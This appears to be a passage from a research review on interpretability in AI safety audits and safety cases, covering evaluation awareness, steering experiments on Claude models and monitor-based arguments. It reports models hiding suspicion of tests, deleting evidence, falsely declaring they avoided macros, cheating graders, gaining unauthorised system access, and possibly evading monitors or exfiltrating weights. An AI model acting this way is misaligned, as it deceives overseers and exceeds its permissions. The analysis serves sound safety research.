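A model's dangerous aim, or its suspicion that it is being tested, might appear as a concept that nothing in the prompt explains, and a tool might well detect it. But the tools gave no uplift on questions like whether the aim caused a particular action. A forum commenter suggested that many of the behaviours CHIVE finds may be simple habits learned from data, with little thought behind them to detect. In one case, a model asked to pick shows from a list of 14 chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the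 show from first to last place on the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Deliberate deception might give a tool more to detect, though the study didn't test this.

### Asking the model itself

Models can also explain themselves, which takes no special tools. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

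*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% counts as a gain of 30%, because it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicted that principle.

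These were decisions about short lists of facts. Self-explanations did worse on the odder behaviours that CHIVE finds, where explanations from two Qwen models without extra training did not help other models predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used CHIVE's results to train each model to read one of its own transcripts and say whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved much, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also got better at judging whether a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

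That breadth is unusual. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which Karvonen and colleagues cite, reports a gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. However, Karvonen and colleagues' own method only matched an outside model without that training. They also taught models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which would be more useful, but the explanations helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

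### Whether models know more about themselves

Self-explanation would be especially valuable if a model could report things about itself that an outsider can't work out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this possibility the privileged access hypothesis. The usual test is to train a second model on the same data about the first and see whether the first still predicts itself better. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa.

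Other results conflict with this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained themselves better than other models did on three kinds of task, including one with the same two models. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations beat those of other models that had made the same decision, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. A small advantage need not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study arguing that a model is better at predicting models that are more like it, and each model is most like itself. On the tasks in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a linear probe using only the model's representation of the input words did as well as the model's own reports.

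*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an "observer" that answers questions about what the assistant did, and rewarded it only for accuracy. On tests for flattery, lying, cheating on code and similar faults, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.828 for a stronger model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

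The gap is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks, because the two larger models did much worse than the transcript reader, which had no training for the task, and may simply have learned it badly. The comparison with the oracle is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that training a model to report on itself can work better than training a separate decoder for its activations. The researchers tested one model and no model organisms with hidden objectives. They also warn that a misaligned assistant could corrupt its observer, since the two share the same weights.

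### Rare and dangerous inputs

CHIVE studies behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses, but the failures that matter most for safety may be extremely rare. If testers see no failure in *N* responses, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *N*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would therefore take about 3 million responses without a failure. A model that failed once in a million requests and handled a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

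Black-box methods can use a small test to predict how a model will behave over many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny, and finds that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 10⁻⁴ chance and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 460.

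When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst outcome among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It would fail if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them, or if it faced a situation unlike any in the test set.

Activations might help estimate the probability of rare failures that are hard to trigger. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set out the problem of doing this without finding an input that causes the failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. They start with typical activations, keep those closest to producing the rare output, vary them slightly and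 repeat. If they keep one activation in ten in each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion.

Methods that searched for actual inputs that cause a failure often found none and estimated its probability as zero, an error that could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids most of these errors. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, an older activation method, which tends to overestimate, scored better than theirs. They tested models with at most four layers, and the "failure" was producing one particular token, which is a much simpler behaviour to predict than deception.

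A predictive test that mattered for safety would probably use failures too rare for an ordinary audit to find but common enough for a much larger search to confirm. Researchers would record their predictions before the search, compare them with those of a transcript reader and a black-box forecast, and penalise missed dangers more than false alarms. Even if a tool did well, researchers would still have to trust it in situations that nobody can stage, such as a real opportunity for the model to cause a catastrophe. A good record on other inputs wouldn't justify that trust without evidence that the same mechanism operates in both cases, and a predictive test alone can't provide that evidence.

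## Audits of models before release

A developer with a new model must decide whether to release it, retrain it or add safeguards. Nobody has planted a flaw in the model, so auditors usually have no known answer to check their findings against, as researchers did in all the tests described so far. The most direct standard for interpretability is whether it changed what a developer knew about a real model, or what the developer did. Anthropic has described several pre-release audits in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

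### Tests that a model can recognise

Many of these audits concern evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words. Awareness can invalidate a behavioural test, because the score then depends on how often the model sees through it:

*measured misbehaviour = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)*

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test cases, never misbehaves when suspicious, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The test will show a misbehavior rate of 2%, but the rate in real use, where the model has no reason to be suspicious, will be 10%. If the model is suspicious in every test case, the measured rate will be 0% however badly it behaves elsewhere.

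Testers can discard answers in which a model says it suspects a test, but a model can also suspect one without saying so. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage of the system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In three families of scenarios, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often said that it recognised the test. Anthropic assumed that it had also recognised the test in the remaining cases, and chose not to publish the full results.

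A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A model can also be wrong about what is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An auditor who learns that a model suspects a test therefore still has to find out whether the suspicion makes its behaviour better or worse.

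### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, scenarios that gave it a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against it. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said the situation looked like a test. That leaves fewer than 20 cases without stated suspicion, and no failures in 20 tries is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%.

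Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out how the model would behave if it were less suspicious. The researchers collected 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, four of which had become more active on such tests over the course of training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The remaining four directions were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then ran the model on the honeypots, steering it away from one direction at a time at every token.

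Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8 or 9 of the 100 cases. For most directions, the misbehavior rate was between 0% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any steering.

The effect varied a lot between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it suspected a test and never misbehaved. Suppressing this awareness led it to sabotage research in one or a few cases, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misbehaviour. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to steering, and when steered on the honeypots, it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part of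 the improvement during training and that the model had also become better behaved for other reasons.

### Revealed behaviour or a side effect

Steering might have damaged Sonnet 4.5 or changed something besides its suspicion, so the 8% may not be the rate at which it would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. In one honeypot, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan is about to uncover its own misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused emphatically and didn't mention a test, but with steering it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this lack of discussion is unusual for misbehaviour that arises without steering. The steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes whatever action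 is available, or made it reason less well.

As its main control, Anthropic suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the others. This caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size. It is weaker evidence against a more specific side effect. A direction could combine suspicion of tests with ethical caution, perhaps because the model often expresses both in the same answers, and subtracting it would then remove both. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics.

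The figure is also imprecise. With 8 failures in 100, the true rate for that direction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. It was the highest rate among the 14 directions the researchers tried, and they tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the answers incoherent, so it probably overstates the method's effect. But a model may represent its suspicion in several ways, and suppressing one could leave the others working. The 8% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the model would fail in real use.

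Two results that don't depend on suppressing anything support the idea that the awareness mattered. In the first, the researchers took 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot and checked whether four of the features predicted its behaviour. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. The second used the models' scores for each possible next token:

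*amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)*

Setting α to 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 4. In one honeypot where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test, the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Neither result is strong, because the features explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour and amplification may introduce suspicions that Sonnet 4.5 lacks.

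A better check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua describes work on model organisms trained to act differently under evaluation. The result for Sonnet 4.5 would be much easier to interpret if suppressing awareness of being tested made such a model behave in tests as it does elsewhere, and did not change a similar model that already behaves the same in both settings.

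Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low deception rates. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought this awareness was not the main cause of the better scores, because the model had also improved on tests it couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. The two views are compatible, and the steering results fit both. Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests, and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release.

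### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used NLAs, and its clearest success was finding training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a case in which an early version of the model replied in Russian to a distressed English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then examined five conversations in which the model switched languages, each time to a different one. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

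This pattern led the researchers to look for the faulty data. Anyone with access to the data could confirm the mismatch without trusting the NLA. The case shows that the tool pointed to a real fault, but not how much longer the search would have taken without it.

The NLA also helped assess whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive when it ignored the rigged calculator. The model gave the right answer without mentioning that the calculator's result differed, which could look like deliberate concealment. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

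A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found more worrying behavior. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't explain the line. The NLA's descriptions presented it as a way to mislead a grader. That reading is plausible, but a careful reader could have found the false declaration in the script without the NLA, which added only a possible motive.

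### Measuring silent suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They flagged the transcript if a second model judged that any description showed awareness of an evaluation.

The researchers applied the method to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, according to Anthropic's summary. For comparison, the researchers checked 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and the method flagged two, both about designing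 evaluations. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations from the Claude website.

Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers used three manipulations in place of a known answer.

| What they changed | Expected effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared tests with real use | More flags on tests | Generally more flags on tests |
| Steered towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer flags | As expected on all six tests tried at both settings |
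| Rewrote test prompts to look more realistic | Fewer flags | Equal or fewer on all 11 tests, some differences within noise |

One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

These results show that the NLA responds to something related to testing, but it is harder to say whether that something is a belief. The judge counted a description such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of science questions). But a student can recognise an exam-style question in a homework book without thinking that an exam is under way. Making the prompt realistic removes both the exam style and any reason for suspicion, so it can't separate their effects. Steering adds a direction for testing to the activations, and any NLA that reads activations should mention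 it. This is a useful check on the NLA, but it doesn't establish that the same content was there without steering.

The percentages also depend on flagging a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions shows awareness. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake, or 18% with 200 descriptions per transcript. The background rate is also imprecise because it rests on two flags in 50 Claude Code conversations, and the true rate could be under 1% or above 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure isn't calibrated and recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions.

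The NLA can also miss suspicion, and on the blackmail test it detected suspicion less often than the model voiced it. This is partly because 50 random tokens may all fall outside a short remark in a long answer. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words that stated it. A transcript without flags is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

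A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might work this out only when asked, or might lie. Those are sensible reasons to want another method, but the researchers don't claim that the NLA does better, and without a comparison, it is unknown how much the NLA improves on asking, if at all.

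### Could someone have guessed?

The appendix to *Would this change your answer?* raises a more basic doubt about the Opus 4.6 cases, which is whether the hypotheses had needed an NLA at all. Supporters often recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses, since NLA descriptions are too unreliable to settle a question. Karvonen and his co-authors, three of whom had also worked on the NLA paper, described four of the published behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows in how many of the ten attempts the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

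| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the rigged calculator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the last case, Opus 4.6 kept giving an answer such as 48 while its own working gave 24, apparently because it had memorised a problem from its training data with the wrong answer attached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected this before they used the NLA, so here the tool supported an existing idea.

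The result considerably weakens the claim that NLAs supplied ideas nobody would have had, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included telling details. An auditor with a list of guesses also still has to find the right one, and persistent references to Russian are some reason to check the data for translation errors first. But the same study found no uplift from NLAs on a task close to choosing between hypotheses. In the language case, an auditor could have searched the training data for each guess in turn, and such a search settled the matter.

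Karvonen and colleagues allow that NLAs may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for unnoticed oddities. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of even a single transcript if it is longer than about ten thousand tokens, and transcripts in production audits are often longer than that.

### Internal evidence in the newest system cards

Anthropic now routinely includes white-box evidence in its audits. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability evidence indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, telling the model more clearly what it may not do might not be enough. The card also reports significant awareness of being tested and graded, some of it unspoken. Digital Applied's (2026)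 guide to the card puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24% during training in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. In 6% of episodes the model was actively exploiting it. The awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, uses a more ambitious measure, which produced the 43% figure given earlier. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, earlier models reached that score less often, in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5,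 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The rise is probably informative if Anthropic used the same tools and judge each time. The 43% itself is a claim about causes, and current tools have had the most trouble revealing causal links. Showing that awareness shaped a choice would require changing the awareness and seeing whether the choice changed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

A simple outside experiment hints at the missing effect on behaviour, which the internal score doesn't measure. peralice tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model cheated much less when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark. It also hardly cheated in most honeypots of another test, but did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. These results are tentative,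 but obtaining them required no access to activations.

Anthropic hedges most of its internal findings. Karvonen and colleagues observe that system cards use interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as unspoken suspicion or a model's reasoning about its grader, and usually warn about how far to trust the tools. The caution is justified, but it makes it hard to tell how much weight the findings carried.

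### What moved Anthropic's decisions

The clearest published change in Anthropic's view of alignment risk came from evidence about model behaviour. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had found the four incidents described earlier when it searched transcripts, and it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Of the white-box tools described here, perhaps only a simple probe could have covered that many transcripts.

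Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a further incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and has since stopped doing so by default. Anthropic had already reported in June that the model was sometimes reckless and appeared to know it. That finding seems to have been broadly right, but the rating changed only after the incidents.

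The faulty language data is the closest thing to a repair that began with interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report finding the data but do not describe retraining the model or delaying a release to do so. For Sonnet 4.5, the steering experiment changed how Anthropic interpreted a score of zero and strengthened its case for more realistic tests. Both are real gains in knowledge, but neither is a documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of something it saw inside a model.

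Outside reviews offer little help in judging how much the internal evidence mattered. None of the three described here repeated a white-box experiment. For METR, an independent evaluator, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had also agreed that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 through an interface that showed the model's reasoning, but it was assessing the model's ability to do AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, based on the published card, that the risk from misalignment remained low.

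The audits may have been useful even though they reversed no decision, because a reassuring result can be worth having if a bad one would have stopped the release. The easiest way for a developer to show that it would have acted on a bad result is to define one beforehand. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour under steering with the 11% rate of the model it was replacing, and 11% would make a reasonable limit. If the steered rate had been 20%, the company would have had to either delay the release or argue that the excess was a side effect of steering, and the experiment didn't rule out either choice.

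## What a safety case would need from interpretability

Anthropic's system cards rarely make clear how much the decision to release a model depended on white-box findings. Anyone who writes a safety case has to explain this, because the case must link each piece of evidence to the case's conclusion.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough", for example a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards. The evidence is mostly test results. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims and explains why the evidence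 supports them. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Suppose a developer claims that a model did not fake good behaviour in its tests, and the evidence is that a deception probe never reached its alarm threshold in 500 tests. This supports the claim only if a model that was faking would have set off the probe, which needs its own evidence. Much of the difficulty of using interpretability in safety cases lies in showing that the evidence supports the claim in this way.

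Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the idea to scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

*risk = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it does)*

If the three probabilities were 50%, 10% and 20%, the risk would be 1%. Tests of the model's abilities can justify lowering the first probability, and safeguards such as monitoring can lower the third. Evidence about the model's aims affects the second, where people mostly hope interpretability will help. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody knew how to make a strong argument about a model's aims, so such arguments could only support a case that relied mainly on the other two probabilities. They also expected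 any numbers to be badly calibrated, and used the formula only to organise the reasoning.

### A safety case built on features

In November 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a case that relies mainly on interpretability. His post, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, is about models at AI Safety Level 4, Anthropic's category for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. The interpretability sketch uses features from an SAE or a similar tool, and its argument comes down to four premises:

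1. Researchers can find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. The model cannot sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without activating these features.
3. The features stay almost silent in ordinary use.
4. If they activate more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

If all four hold, a model can't do much sabotage before the company withdraws it. To test the method, one team would train a model organism to misbehave undetected, and another would try to catch it. Researchers would also use features to steer the model and see whether it behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

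Of the other two sketches, one relies on safeguards that should work even if the model is malign, and the other on checking whether training rewards deception. Grosse presents all three as hypothetical and says none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. An SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training text, and these features should be very rare. If one is active on a single token in a billion, ten billion tokens of training text will contain about ten examples. Labelling a feature normally requires examples too.

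Researchers would therefore have to look beyond ordinary use. Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways to do this, such as training the SAE on an earlier version of the model, running the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write, or telling it to behave badly. All of these rely on the feature meaning the same thing when the model later plans harm on its own. He thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to make this likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

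One contributor to the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested combining features. The alarm might go off when a feature for harmful intent is active but the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

Later experiments give some support to both sides. OpenAI's toxic persona feature generalized from dubious characters in ordinary text to the model's own conduct, but Apollo's deception probe mostly failed to generalize from lies a model was prompted to tell to lies it was trained to tell. Finding a feature for broad malice now looks feasible, but it is much less certain that one can be found for a careful schemer's plans.

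### Whether harm could bypass the feature

The sketch's most demanding premise is that sabotage always activates a known feature. To support it, researchers would switch the feature off in a model organism and check whether the sabotage stops. If it does, the feature was necessary for that behaviour in that organism.

A reader of the sketch objected that this is far from showing that the feature is necessary for sabotage in general. An unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage, or the mechanism might not consist of features at all. The reader expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, because a more capable model can cause harm in more ways. The problem already occurs in small networks, where two explanations that share no components can both match the same network on every input.

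Another reader would be convinced if researchers found a feature that was necessary in every case of sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and didn't search much through those same cases to find it. This reader would then be at least 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt in real use. If each alarm led to a shutdown, the risk would fall by a factor of about five.

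That would be a very good result, though the same reader thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature. The source of the remaining 20% also matters. If the alarm misses one attempt in five at random, a model that keeps trying will soon be caught. But if the 20% is the chance that this model's sabotage doesn't use the feature at all, the alarm could miss every attempt.

A model might also learn to avoid activating the feature. The sketch assumes that this would take abilities well beyond what is plausible unless the model gets some signal about what the monitor detects, so developers should not train the model against the features that the case relies on. It notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One commenter proposed a test that researchers could already run, using the feature Anthropic had found for the Golden Gate Bridge. They could ask Claude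 to write a San Francisco travel guide while activating this feature as little as possible, and see whether more capable models do better.

### Silence and rollback

Ordinary use includes crime novels, war games and research on AI safety, all of which involve harmful plans. If a model has 100 million conversations before its successor replaces it, and the company tolerates five alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 in 20 million. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini wrongly flagged about 1 in 140 ordinary short prompts, though it had a different purpose and much looser requirements.

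A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more sabotage, which undermines the premise that sabotage always sets it off. The sketch also includes detailed analysis of flagged sessions. This would remove many false alarms, but the safety case would depend on the people or models doing the analysis as well as on the features.

Goldowsky-Dill thought the problem was easier for features of medium concern, such as deception, which are harmful only in some contexts. A model can lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman, so examples are plentiful. But such a feature will also be active in many innocent conversations, so its activation alone can't justify withdrawing a model.

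The rollback also has to come in time. Balesni and colleagues point out that a short sequence of actions, such as a model copying its own weights to a server outside the company, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Withdrawing the model the next day would then achieve little. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Samuel Bowman (2025) said that no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling case that it would notice and stop an attempt. Response time and users' privacy were among the difficulties. Interpretability can't solve these problems, and a safety case that relies on features has them too.

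### What a clean result is worth

Suppose researchers plant 14 flaws and a tool catches all of them, as Khilar's method did with 14 ordinary backdoors. A tool that misses a share *m* of such flaws will catch 14 in a row with probability (1 − *m*)¹⁴. When *m* is 19%, this probability is about 5%, so the perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 19%. For *n* flaws, all caught, the limit is:

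*highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Anthropic's blind audit of three saboteurs belongs in the top row, though the researchers meant only to check that the audit works in basic cases.

Even these limits hold only if the planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws that matter. Tools can do much worse on flaws planted more realistically. And 14 flaws planted with the same recipe may provide little more evidence than one.

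The miss rate determines how reassuring a clean result is. If the chance of a flaw was *p* before the test, and the tool never gives false alarms, then:

*chance of a flaw after a clean result = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)*

If the prior chance of a flaw (*p*) is 10% and the tool's miss rate (*m*) is 19%, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2%. If the tool misses 94% of real flaws, as activation oracles did with one kind of distilled model organism, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 9.5%. The developer sees the same result in both cases. Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no flaw, because nobody has measured the miss rate for flaws that arise by themselves.

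The better of these two results would lower the risk in the earlier example from 1% to about 0.2%. That is a large improvement, but the risk would still be far above one in ten million.

### Sole support, extra layer or check

How good an interpretability tool must be depends on the rest of the safety case. If the case rests on the tool alone, readers must accept every premise in Grosse's sketch, and the tool must very rarely miss a flaw. For example, to reduce a 10% chance of a hidden flaw to 0.1%, it would have to miss less than 1% of such flaws. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the tool to catch every one of more than 300 independent, realistic planted flaws. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, and no tool has come close to catching them all.

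Interpretability could instead be one of several independent safeguards. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy in which developers use several safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned model, so no single one has to be perfect.

Layers of testing are much less useful if they miss the same flaws. Suppose a behavioural test and a white-box test each miss 20% of flaws. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% of flaws will be missed by both. But if 10% of flaws are of a kind that neither test can detect, and the tests' other failures are unrelated, about 11% will be missed by both.

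White-box tools plausibly fail independently of black-box tests, since a model probably has much less control over its activations than over its words. This is less plausible for an NLA, which starts as a copy of the model under audit. Black-box and white-box tools both did badly on the hardest AuditBench models, which suggests that their failures overlap. A developer who wants to count interpretability as a separate layer should run both kinds of test on the same model organisms and report how many flaws neither caught.

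Developers can also use interpretability to check whether other evidence is sound. Test results mean little if the model fakes good behaviour in honeypots or sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on tests of dangerous abilities. Balesni and colleagues would start by reading the model's written reasoning. They think developers might need white-box probes to detect faking if the model can scheme without writing anything incriminating, though such methods were mostly untested in 2024.

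This use seems the most realistic for current tools. The tool has to answer only one question, such as whether the model suspects a test, about a limited set of transcripts, so people can follow up on every alarm. Researchers can also intervene on the model to test whether what the tool detects affects its behavior, as Anthropic did when it suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The check would still miss some scheming models. Balesni and colleagues note that a scheming model might believe a honeypot is real and pass it anyway, because the opportunity looks too risky or because the model rarely acts. A model that misbehaves at one opportunity in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots in a row, but would misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities. A tool that looks for suspicion of a test would not detect this model. A tool that detects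 the aim to scheme might do better, if the model represents that aim even when it decides not to act.

Balesni and colleagues also require that the honeypots cover diverse situations and that nobody later modifies the model in ways that make scheming more likely. They did not think developers had yet met all the requirements for this kind of argument.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first full attempt at such a case, for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. It is called a risk report because it estimates the risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that the risk met a threshold set in advance.

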